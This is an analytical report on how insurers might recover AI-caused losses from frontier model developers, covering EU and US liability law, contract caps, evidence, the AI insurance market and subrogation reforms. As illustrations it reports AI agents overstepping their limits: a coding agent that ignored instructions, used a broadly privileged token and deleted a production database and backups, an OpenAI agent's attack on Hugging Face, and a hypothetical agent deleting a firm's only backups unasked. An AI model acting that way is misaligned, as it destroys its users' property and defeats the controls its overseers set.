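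An insurer generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the country has put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, the insurer has to use the older law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Member states may make the rules stricter or weaker only where the directive allows it. Finland, for example, will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that might make it easier to qualify for the presumption in complex cases, and Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

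The start date adds to the delay. A model that went on sale in November 2026 stays under the old directive unless the developer substantially modifies it, while a new model released in January 2027 falls under the new one. This should matter less for AI than for cars or boilers because developers replace their models often. Even so, a high court probably won't rule on a claim against a model developer for years.

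### Negligence and product liability in America

Insurers can already sue developers under American law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer that releases a model carelessly can therefore be liable in negligence. As of 2024, most courts that had considered the question treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical one.

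In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida went further in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed her son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot. The judge let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The European directive draws a similar line between software and information. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component because it had allegedly helped integrate its models into the app.

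The second part of the ruling matters more here because it allowed a claim against the company that allegedly supplied the model to the product's builder. But it was an early ruling on what the mother had alleged, and no appeal court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The case also concerned a death. If a business has only lost money, a judge who accepts that a chatbot is a product could still use the economic loss rule to bar its claim.

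In a later and much longer analysis, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law fits frontier models better than product liability does. One reason is that product liability may not cover some of the ways developers handle their models, including releasing open models, giving selected customers private access and using models inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face arose from internal use. OpenAI was testing the agent and had not sold it to anyone, so the victims' insurers might do better to allege negligence than a defective product.

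Ramakrishnan proposes two changes that would make negligence claims easier to win:

- Courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.
- When a model does something like an intentional tort or a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people legitimately expect, a jury should be able to hear the case without further evidence that the developer was careless.

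The victims of the Hugging Face attack would benefit from both changes, since breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it. The surveying firm's position is less clear. An agent that deletes the only backups does not perform as people expect, so the second change could apply. But the firm's loss is economic, and the first change covers economic losses only when the model's behaviour resembles serious wrongdoing. A human assistant who made the same mistake would more likely be careless than guilty of serious wrongdoing.

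Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is persuasive on scope, because negligence applies to anything a developer does with a model. The case is weaker on safety research, which courts cannot easily judge. Rosenberg and Adediran make a similar argument about medical devices. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability alone cannot govern frontier AI and concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed.

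### Bills that would name the developer

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers. It does not seem to have become law. California made a smaller change that took effect in January 2026. Defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

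A more detailed example is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, wrote it. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could avoid this only by proving that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) and the builder's written instructions to the model would not count as substantial alterations.

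Everyone in the supply chain whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm could be liable for the full amount. Anyone who paid could seek contributions from the rest, and the court would divide the cost partly according to who knew about the model's risks. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

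The part of the bill most useful to the surveying firm is the list of factors a court must consider in deciding whether a model is defective. One factor is whether a model that works interactively with a person lets that person approve each action, and an agent that deletes backups without asking would seem not to. But the bill does not define "harm" and otherwise relies on the state's existing product liability law, so a court could find the model defective and still reject the claim under the economic loss rule.

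### What the contracts allow

Even a good legal claim may be worth little if a contract limits it. In versions from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms capped each company's liability at what the customer had paid it in the previous 12 months. Both companies excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and neither guaranteed that the model's output would be correct. They promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not against claims that the model had hurt someone or destroyed data. OpenAI's 2023 terms also sent most disputes to arbitration. Both companies revise their terms often, so the details may have changed by late 2026, and large customers can negotiate better terms.

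In the $400,000 example, the builder settled with the firm for $300,000 and recovered $120,000 of that from the developer. Suppose the builder had paid the developer $60,000 to use the model that year. A cap at 12 months of fees would limit the builder's recovery to $60,000, so the developer would pay for 15% of the harm instead of 30%.

The cap applies to all the builder's claims combined. If the same fault destroyed the records of ten customers like the surveying firm, the loss would be $4 million and the developer would still owe $60,000, or 1.5% of it. The cap therefore weakens the safety incentive most when one fault in a model harms many people, which is also when a fix would do the most good.

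The builder's contract with the firm can stop the claim earlier. Suppose it caps the builder's liability at a year's fees of $9,000, which binds both the firm and the insurer. In a state with the made-whole rule, the firm recovers its $50,000 deductible before the insurer receives anything, so the insurer would get none of the $9,000. Under that rule, an insurer with a 50% chance of winning would expect to cover its $150,000 in legal costs only if the cap were more than $350,000, or about 39 years of fees.

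The insurer might avoid both caps by suing the developer directly, because the firm has no contract with the developer and the cap in the developer's terms does not normally bind the firm. But the insurer would then have to sue in tort for lost data, with the difficulties that involves. The builder may also have written its customer agreement so that the cap protects its suppliers, much as Barracuda required Fusion to do.

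A waiver of subrogation leaves the insurer with no claim. Businesses often agree to one so that their insurers will not sue their partners during a project. Many policies permit a waiver signed before a loss, but a policyholder that signs one afterwards can lose its cover. Depending on the wording, the firm might still be able to claim its $50,000 deductible, though few would spend $150,000 to do so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not seem to have included an express waiver, and they had little need for one because a low liability cap already limited what an insurer could recover.

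| Contract terms | Builder pays the firm and its insurer | Developer then pays the builder | Share of the $400,000 the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $300,000 | $120,000 | 30% |
| Developer's liability to builder capped at $60,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | 15% |
| Builder's liability to firm capped at $9,000 | $0, as nobody sues | $0 | 0% |
| Firm has waived subrogation | $0, as the insurer cannot sue | $0 | 0% |

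OpenAI's terms did not apply the cap to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and courts in many states would not enforce a cap in such cases anyway. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model often deleted backups, and it had released the model without a warning, the builder might recover the full $120,000, but only if someone found those test results.

### When the victim is a stranger

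Suppose the agent instead leaves a gas pipe off one of the firm's site plans. A digger hits the pipe, and the explosion injures a passer-by, whose health insurer pays $400,000 in medical bills. The passer-by never agreed to anyone's terms, so no cap, arbitration clause or waiver normally binds the health insurer. The economic loss rule doesn't apply either. If a court put 30% of the responsibility on the developer, the developer would owe $120,000 regardless of its contracts with customers.

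The developer might be able to pass that cost on, though. OpenAI's terms required business customers to indemnify it, or pay its damages and legal costs, if outsiders brought claims over the applications those customers built. If the builder in this example had agreed to such a term and could pay, the developer could recover the whole $120,000 from it. If the builder had only $40,000, the developer would bear the other $80,000. Either way, the indemnity would shift cost away from the company that can change the model. The Future of Life Institute lists contracts that shift liability this way among its reasons for the model bill, which would void them.

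Unlike strangers to the developer, people who use its own chatbot have accepted its consumer terms. American courts are often reluctant to enforce a liability cap against someone with a physical injury, but they enforce many arbitration clauses. In Europe, the directive bars any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability under it to the injured person. An insurer that takes over a patient's claim should benefit from that ban.

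The directive protects builders less than it protects patients. It lets a builder agree not to seek recourse from a supplier of faulty software if the supplier is a small enterprise. Frontier developers are too big to qualify. A court might conclude that large suppliers cannot use such agreements, but the directive does not say so and otherwise leaves recourse to national law. It is therefore uncertain whether a frontier developer's 12-month cap would be enforceable.

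### Proving that the model was at fault

Even if the contracts allow a claim, the insurer still has to show that the model caused the loss, rather than the builder's software or the customer's settings. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* gives the example of a 2026 incident in which a coding agent from the company Cursor deleted a production database and its backups at a business called PocketOS. The agent was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had instructions to leave the production system alone, but it found an access token with very broad permissions and used it.

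More than one party could be to blame for that. An insurer suing Anthropic would point out that the model did not follow an instruction, which suggests a fault in the model. Anthropic could point out that no technical barrier enforced the instruction and that somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

To settle such a dispute, investigators need to know more than what the agent did. They need to reconstruct the state of the whole system at the time, including the instructions, the documents the agent had retrieved, the exact version of the model, the tools it called and the approvals it received. The evidence is usually in several hands:

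| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, permissions, backup settings | Deployer | Misuse or careless setup |
| Builder's instructions to the model, tool calls, approval steps | Product builder | Faulty integration |
| Model version, test results, reports of similar failures | Model developer | A fault in the model, and whether the developer knew |

With enough of this, the insurer could have an expert rebuild the surveying firm's setup and repeat the employee's request 1,000 times with the original model and 1,000 times with a rival developer's. If the agent deleted the backups in 30 runs with the original model but only two with the rival's, that would be good evidence of a fault in the original model. If it deleted them about 30 times with each, the builder's instructions or the firm's permissions would be the more likely cause. If a simple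 confirmation step prevented every deletion with either model, the builder would have a hard time explaining why it left that step out.

Such an experiment is not conclusive. The developer may have retired the version in question, and the expert may be unable to reproduce what was in the agent's memory that day. Under the European directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the insurer would need to argue that 30 deletions in 1,000 is less safe than people are entitled to expect. That seems fairly easy to argue when the agent deletes someone's only backups.

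Timing may be a bigger problem. In 2025, OpenAI's default for business customers who connected to its models was to delete their requests and the answers after 30 days. If an insurer takes two months to investigate a claim, the developer may no longer have the exchange. As soon as the insurer hears of a loss, it should therefore ask the deployer, the builder and the developer to preserve their records. The builder's logs may matter most, since they can contain both what the builder sent to the model and what came back.

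An American insurer that has filed a suit can usually demand documents from companies it has not sued, so it could sue only the builder and still ask for the developer's test results. The disclosure duty in the European directive applies only to the parties in the case, so an insurer there that sues only the builder would need a national rule to get documents from the developer.

The value of these documents also gives developers a reason not to create them. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage frontier developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find, although society depends heavily on them to do both. A developer that tests whether its model deletes backups might prevent many losses, but it creates the evidence an insurer needs to prove gross negligence and avoid the liability cap. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a court could hold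 the lack of such a test against the developer, so developers would have less to gain by pleading ignorance.

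## The AI insurance market: what is covered, who would sue and what developers could pay

An insurer can take over a claim against a developer only after it has paid for a loss. In late 2026 insurers still pay for many losses involving AI, mostly because their policies do not mention it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers were in the same position with hacking about twenty years ago. They responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance, and some have begun to do the same with AI.

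### Exclusions for AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG4047, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation of AI use would be enough to trigger it. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

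AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, but it isn't clear how many businesses they affect. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

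A July report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells tools for assessing AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost AI cover anyway. Both companies gain when customers worry about gaps. The most likely picture is that most business policies still don't mention AI, while a growing minority exclude it.

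Most of the reported exclusions are in liability policies. Form CG4047, for example, does not affect what a victim's own health or home insurer pays. A health insurer normally pays for treatment whatever caused the illness, so it would presumably pay if a chatbot's advice put someone in hospital. Nobody seems to have surveyed health and home insurers about AI, so this is an inference.

The exclusions could still change who gets sued. A product builder without liability cover may be unable to pay a judgment, which gives the victim's insurer more reason to pursue the developer. But if the builder's liability insurer pays nothing, it has nothing to recover from the developer.

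Exclusions could also hide AI's role in losses, because a business whose policy excludes AI-related losses has a reason to describe one as an ordinary software failure or an employee's mistake. If its insurer believes this description and pays, the insurer will not know it has a claim against a developer.

### What the victim's own insurance leaves out

CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, coverage is available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. The table makes the gap look bigger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to cover patent infringement. But the table dates from October 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect, so some of the available coverage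 may since have become harder to buy.

Cyber policies generally cover privacy and security breaches that involve AI, though some insurers cap payouts for AI losses at a fraction of the policy's limit. A cyber policy is less certain to cover the surveying firm's deleted records. After the Hugging Face attack, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If a user means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

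Companies usually need a separate crime policy to cover theft of money, and most do not carry one. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate its executives. If an insurer did pay for such a loss, it would have to identify the model the criminals used before it could claim against the developer.

Several kinds of harm fall largely outside first-party insurance:

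- pain and suffering, and most emotional distress
- damage to a person's reputation
- discrimination, for example by a hiring tool
- savings lost on bad financial advice
- copyright infringement

Life insurance does pay when somebody dies, but life insurers generally have no right of subrogation.

These gaps matter because they include many of the largest claims against developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over copyright, and Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries. Tufts Now describes a suit against OpenAI over its chatbot's design, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. A health insurer might have paid a hospital bill in a case like that, but most of the damages would belong to the family. The insured share of the harms that cost developers most could therefore be well below the 60% assumed in the pass-through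 formula.

### Policies written for AI

A small market sells cover that names AI explicitly. CSIS gives these examples:

| Insurer or seller | Available since | What the policy covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | An AI system that performs below an agreed standard | No figure |
| AXA XL | October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement and some regulatory violations | No figure |
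| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | No figure |
| CFC | June 2026 | AI losses, across seven existing types of policy | No figure |
| Armilla | No figure | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | No figure | AI losses | $50 million |

These limits would easily cover the surveying firm's $400,000. But AXA XL's cover applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it leaves out businesses that use a service such as ChatGPT. Those are the businesses whose insurers would most often have a claim against a developer.

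Munich Re's policy is best suited to quick payment, because the insurer and the customer agree on an error rate beforehand and nobody has to prove fault. If the customer is a business that bought the AI system, the insurer could claim against the supplier after paying. If the supplier bought the policy to back its own guarantee, the insurer could claim only against companies further upstream, because an insurer generally cannot sue its own policyholder over a loss the policy covers.

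### Whether insurers would sue a developer

There is little direct evidence, because insurers have sued software suppliers such as Blackbaud but have apparently never brought a subrogation claim against a model developer. What follows is mostly inference about insurers' motives.

Individual AI losses are often too small to justify a lawsuit. For example, a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an insurer may expect to face the same developer again, and winning the first case could make later claims easier.

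Suppose an insurer has paid 30 claims of $350,000 each over the same fault in a model. The first lawsuit would cost $1.5 million, mostly for experts and documents, and has a 30% chance of success. The expected recovery on that claim alone is $105,000, far less than the lawsuit would cost. But if a win would lead the developer to settle the other 29 claims for $200,000 each, after costs, the win would be worth $6.15 million. The expected recovery would then be about $1.85 million, which is more than the lawsuit would cost, so the insurer sues.

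If three insurers had paid ten claims each, a win would be worth only $2.15 million to any one of them, and a 30% chance of winning would give the suit an expected value of $645,000. Each would prefer to let another sue first. They could share the cost of suing, as the insurers suing Blackbaud, Hyundai and Kia have presumably done. But the developer could offer the first insurer a generous confidential settlement, which would cost the developer less than a public defeat that encouraged the others to sue.

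A precedent could also hurt the insurer that wins it. Companies such as Travelers and Chubb sell both property and liability insurance. A ruling that a language model is a product would help these insurers recover what they paid on property claims, but it would also help people sue the software companies these insurers cover. An insurer that has excluded AI from its liability policies would lose less from such a ruling, so the exclusions might make some insurers more willing to sue.

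Commercial ties might also deter insurers from suing developers. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote AIUC's July report, and insurers use AI themselves, presumably including models from companies they might sue. There is no evidence that any insurer has dropped a claim for this reason, and large companies often sue their suppliers. The victim's ties to the developer may matter more. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and by August OpenAI had not agreed. If a victim accepted such a deal and signed away its claims before its insurer paid, the insurer could have no claim left to bring against the developer.

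### Lessons from cyber insurance

Optimists about insurance and AI safety mostly expect the developer's own liability insurer to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous behaviour.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can give AI developers safety incentives, because cyber insurers did so badly at encouraging better security. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so much that they doubled or tripled many premiums. To judge a customer's security, insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium.

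Insurers also lacked good evidence about which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want findings written down. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI. They think insurers will often help developers limit their liability without making AI systems safer. They prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can learn to do better. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. AI systems are also cheap to test compared with a nuclear plant. Even crude premiums could slow a reckless industry if they rise with the amount of AI a company deploys. (Trout works for AIUC but finished the research before joining.)

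The cyber evidence favours Schwarcz and Wolff so far. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit by charging enough in total, even if their customers have not become safer. Trout's better example is nuclear power, where insurers once estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That proved roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Still, the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, and they change far more slowly than AI models.

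Trout does not expect insurance to make AI developers safer by default. For that to happen, insurers must knowingly cover catastrophic risks, have the expertise and access to monitor developers, and face liability rules clear enough that hiring lawyers is not the cheapest way to cut losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that one specialised insurer covering the major developers would work best, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Developers are unlikely to set one up unprompted, so the paper favours a carefully designed requirement to insure.

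Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic that AI cover will exist. Existing liability policies already cover many AI claims without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance grew into a $16.6 billion American business. They also want courts to treat bodily injury and property damage separately from other AI losses, so that doubts about insuring one kind of loss do not affect the others. Their prediction is plausible, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. The prediction is also compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's view, because an insurance market can pay victims reliably without improving safety.

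### How the arguments apply to the victim's insurer

| Argument | Developer's own liability insurer | Victim's insurer claiming against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little data to price AI risk | A serious problem | A smaller problem, since it has to prove past losses and not predict the developer's future ones |
| Insurers cannot tell which developers are careful | A serious problem | No problem before a loss, but it may have to prove carelessness in court |
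| Nobody knows which safeguards work best | It may require the wrong ones | The developer chooses, though a negligence claim must identify a missing precaution |
| Lawyers hide what went wrong | It may encourage this | It suffers from this, because it needs the evidence |
| Insurers can inspect and set conditions | Yes, by contract | No, because it has no contract with the developer |
| Insurance makes the developer less careful | Yes, unless premiums respond | No, because it does not protect the developer |

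Several of Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts therefore apply less strongly to recovery claims. A health insurer can try to recover its costs from a developer without understanding the developer's safety programme. Trout's main reasons for hope mostly don't apply either, since the victim's insurer cannot inspect a frontier model or charge its developer a higher premium.

Schwarcz and Wolff note that when a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. This problem is more serious for recovery claims than for liability insurance, because a developer's liability insurer hears about claims against its customer, while the victim's insurer has to notice AI's role before it can begin a recovery claim. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, the questions cyber insurers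 usually ask after a loss may also miss the cause.

### Developers' own insurance

Frontier developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as other companies of their size. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Semafor notes that the report included conflicting figures, but even $300 million would cover only a small part of a multibillion-dollar lawsuit. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

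Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The warning appears in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Its insurance also did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

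OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers that companies set up and own to insure themselves. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because the money stays within the group.

Trout dislikes captives because they are not independent enough to make their owner behave. That is a fair criticism of captives as regulators, but self-insurance has an advantage for recovery claims. An outside insurer with a fixed premium would cover most of the developer's cost, but if a captive pays and buys no outside cover, the developer bears all of it. The shortage of insurance therefore strengthens the safety incentive from each successful claim, as long as the developer can afford to pay.

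### What developers can afford

Anthropic could afford to pay large claims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds in October at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but this came mostly from revaluing notes as its share price rose, and its cash flow was positive. Its public offering in November sold about $81 billion of shares, but not all of that money went to Anthropic, because the filing had provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares.

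OpenAI's position is less secure. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). Its valuation is $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In early December it was still preparing to sell shares and reportedly wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). A company that depends on investors can still pay large damages while they remain confident, but it could lose that ability quickly.

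Either company could pay any ordinary recovery claim, so the greater worry is that such claims would be too small to notice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic's models caused $1 billion of harm a year. At the 7.2% pass-through rate, insurers would recover $72 million from Anthropic, or about nine hours of its third-quarter revenue. At the 1.6% rate suggested by health insurers' records, they would recover $16 million, or about two hours of revenue.

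Small sums can still justify small improvements. If a confirmation step before deleting files cost $2 million to build and prevented a tenth of the $72 million, it would save the developer $7.2 million. A profit-seeking company should build it, whatever its revenue, if someone there notices the saving.

Anthropic says in its IPO filing that it may hold back a model for more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Losing 1% of a quarter's revenue to a delay would cost $168 million, more than twice the year's recoveries in the example. Trout argues that developers are in a race in which the winner could take most of an enormous market. If so, recovery claims of this size might lead developers to fix known faults but would rarely persuade them to delay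 a release.

The indemnities in Anthropic's filing, which are promises to cover certain losses of other companies, could raise its costs. Sellers reports that some have no limit. But if they mostly concern intellectual property, as developers' standard indemnities do, they will do little to help insurers' recovery claims.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Thousands of businesses can use the same model, so one fault can affect all of them at once. An update that makes an agent delete files slightly too readily could affect every customer on the same morning. A fault may also do damage for some time before anyone notices. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before a person catches it, leading to thousands of identical claims where there might have been one bad unit.

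This is a problem for insurers because they rely on losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. It expects 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $13 million. If all the businesses use one model and the losses come only from a shared fault, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion available at all times.

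Cyber failures can also hit many companies at once. AI may be worse, but only in degree. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that companies everywhere depend on Windows and on a few cloud providers, and CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers at once. CSIS therefore seems to overstate the difference when it argues that AI is very different from cyber risk because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to every other user of the same software.

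A shared fault has some advantages for recovery claims. The insurer can use the same proof in every claim, and $1 billion of losses is well worth a lawsuit. A small product builder could not pay that much, but Anthropic could pay it several times over if its contracts did not cap its liability. The insurer would still have to pay its customers first and might wait years for the money. It would also be relying on one developer for repayment, so if that developer failed, the insurer would lose most of its recoveries at once.

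### When nobody can pay

A large enough catastrophe would defeat both halves of the proposal. According to Trout, the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. If the victims' insurers run out of money or have excluded the loss, they do not pay, so they have little or nothing to recover.

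A large enough disaster would also exhaust the developer's money. Suppose an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage and its developer had $131 billion. Victims and insurers together could recover at most 13 cents per dollar of damage, and they would have to share the developer's money with its other creditors, who might include sellers of computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. The developer's stock market value would not help much, because it would probably fall after such an event.

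This limits deterrence even if courts and insurers work perfectly. A developer worth $500 billion would lose everything in a catastrophe that caused $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution that halved the damage would save it nothing. It would still gain from making the catastrophe less likely, but not enough. Cutting the probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the developer at most $500 million. The developer would therefore reject a precaution costing $600 million, even though society would benefit from it.

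Anthropic also tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If humanity went extinct, no insurer would be left to bring a claim, so something other than the prospect of repaying an insurer would have to deter developers.

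## Proposals that would pass more of the cost to developers

Several legal changes could make developers pay more than they would now. None has been tested on AI, and most come from writing about cars, doctors or medical devices. They affect different terms of the pass-through formula: how much of the harm insurers pay for, how much of that they try to recover, how often they succeed, and how much they then collect.

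### Selling the whole claim to the insurer

A subrogated insurer can normally recover no more than it paid. *Deregulating Insurance Subrogation* (Rosenberg, 2002) proposes removing that limit. People would sign over any future injury claim when they bought a policy, and the insurer would keep everything a court awarded, including punitive damages and damages for pain and suffering. The policy would still pay only for monetary losses such as medical bills and lost wages. In return, the premium would fall by the amount the insurer expected to win on average.

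This plan, called unlimited subrogation, would raise the first term of the formula because the insurer could claim for harm it did not cover. If monetary and non-monetary losses are about equal, a health insurer that has paid $100,000 could claim $200,000. It would also sue more often, because larger claims are more likely to justify the legal costs. If a suit costs $50,000 and has a 30% chance of winning, the expected recovery is $30,000 on a $100,000 claim, which is too little to justify suing, but $60,000 on a $200,000 claim, which is enough. The plan would do much less for the surveying firm's insurer, which could claim $400,000 instead of $350,000.

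*Unlimited Subrogation* (Reinker and Rosenberg, 2007) applies the idea to medical malpractice. Patients' insurers would face doctors' liability insurers repeatedly, so both sides would have reason to drop weak arguments and agree on a cheaper way to settle. Something similar could happen between large health insurers and a few frontier developers.

One objection to unlimited subrogation is that people may not understand what they are giving up. Maher and Pathak's *Understanding and Problematizing Contractual Tort Subrogation* begins with a case under the existing rules, in which a truck crash left Deborah Shank permanently brain-damaged. After legal fees and other expenses, $417,000 of her $700,000 settlement remained for her care. Walmart, her former employer, claimed all of it. Under unlimited subrogation, her legal claim over the crash would have belonged to her insurer from the start.

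Rosenberg answers that people get the value of their claims in advance through lower premiums, and would not choose to buy insurance against pain. Polinsky and Shavell's model supports this, but its policyholders understand the contract and get the full premium reduction. Someone who joins an employer's health plan may not understand the contract or get the full reduction.

Victims would also lose control of their cases. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death may want a public trial, while their insurer may prefer a confidential settlement. Reinker and Rosenberg think insurers could keep patients' cooperation fairly easily. That seems plausible when the insurer needs medical records, which a health insurer can often get anyway, but less plausible when it needs years of private chatbot conversations.

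A third problem is that a dominant insurer could keep the recoveries without lowering premiums. Rosenberg hopes that lawyers and investors would bid against insurers for people's claims and push up the price. The developer would pay the same damages whoever kept the money, so this problem concerns fairness to policyholders more than safety. Nobody seems to have proposed unlimited subrogation for AI, and Abraham's similar plan concerns tort law in general.

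### Using victims' claims to pay for no-fault benefits

In *Harnessing the Liability Lottery*, O'Connell (1979) had already suggested a version that gives people more cover instead of a lower premium. They would buy no-fault accident insurance in blocks of $10,000 and transfer their injury claims to the insurer in return. They would have to do this before any accident, because otherwise people with good claims would keep them and the insurer would have nothing to pay everyone else with.

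In O'Connell's example, someone with $10,000 of cover suffers $30,000 of economic loss and $25,000 of pain and suffering. The insurer pays the first $10,000 automatically. If the injurer is liable for everything, the insurer also passes on the other $20,000 of economic loss, without deducting legal costs, and keeps the $25,000 to help fund benefits for people who have nobody to sue. In an ordinary lawsuit, the victim would win $55,000 and pay a lawyer a third of it, leaving $36,667. So a victim with a good case receives $30,000, about $6,700 less than from a lawsuit, but part of the payment is guaranteed and the victim doesn't have to sue.

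The insurer might settle for too little, perhaps as part of a bulk deal with another insurer. O'Connell would let the policyholder take the insurer to arbitration over how much economic loss the injurer owed. This would protect the victim's money but wouldn't provide a public hearing.

Like Rosenberg's plan, O'Connell's raises the first term of the formula, and it could also create cover for people who have none. But it might lead to more lawsuits, because a company that owned a claim would hold out for more than a individual who feared losing. O'Connell quotes a correspondent's example of a $100,000 claim with an even chance of success and legal costs of $5,000 for each side. The company would accept no less than $45,000, and the defendant would pay up to $55,000. The individual would accept less, which leaves more room for a settlement. O'Connell replies that experienced claims staff misjudge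 cases less often, and that litigation does less damage once the victim has been paid. The tougher bargaining would help deterrence, because developers could no longer settle for less when plaintiffs were afraid of losing.

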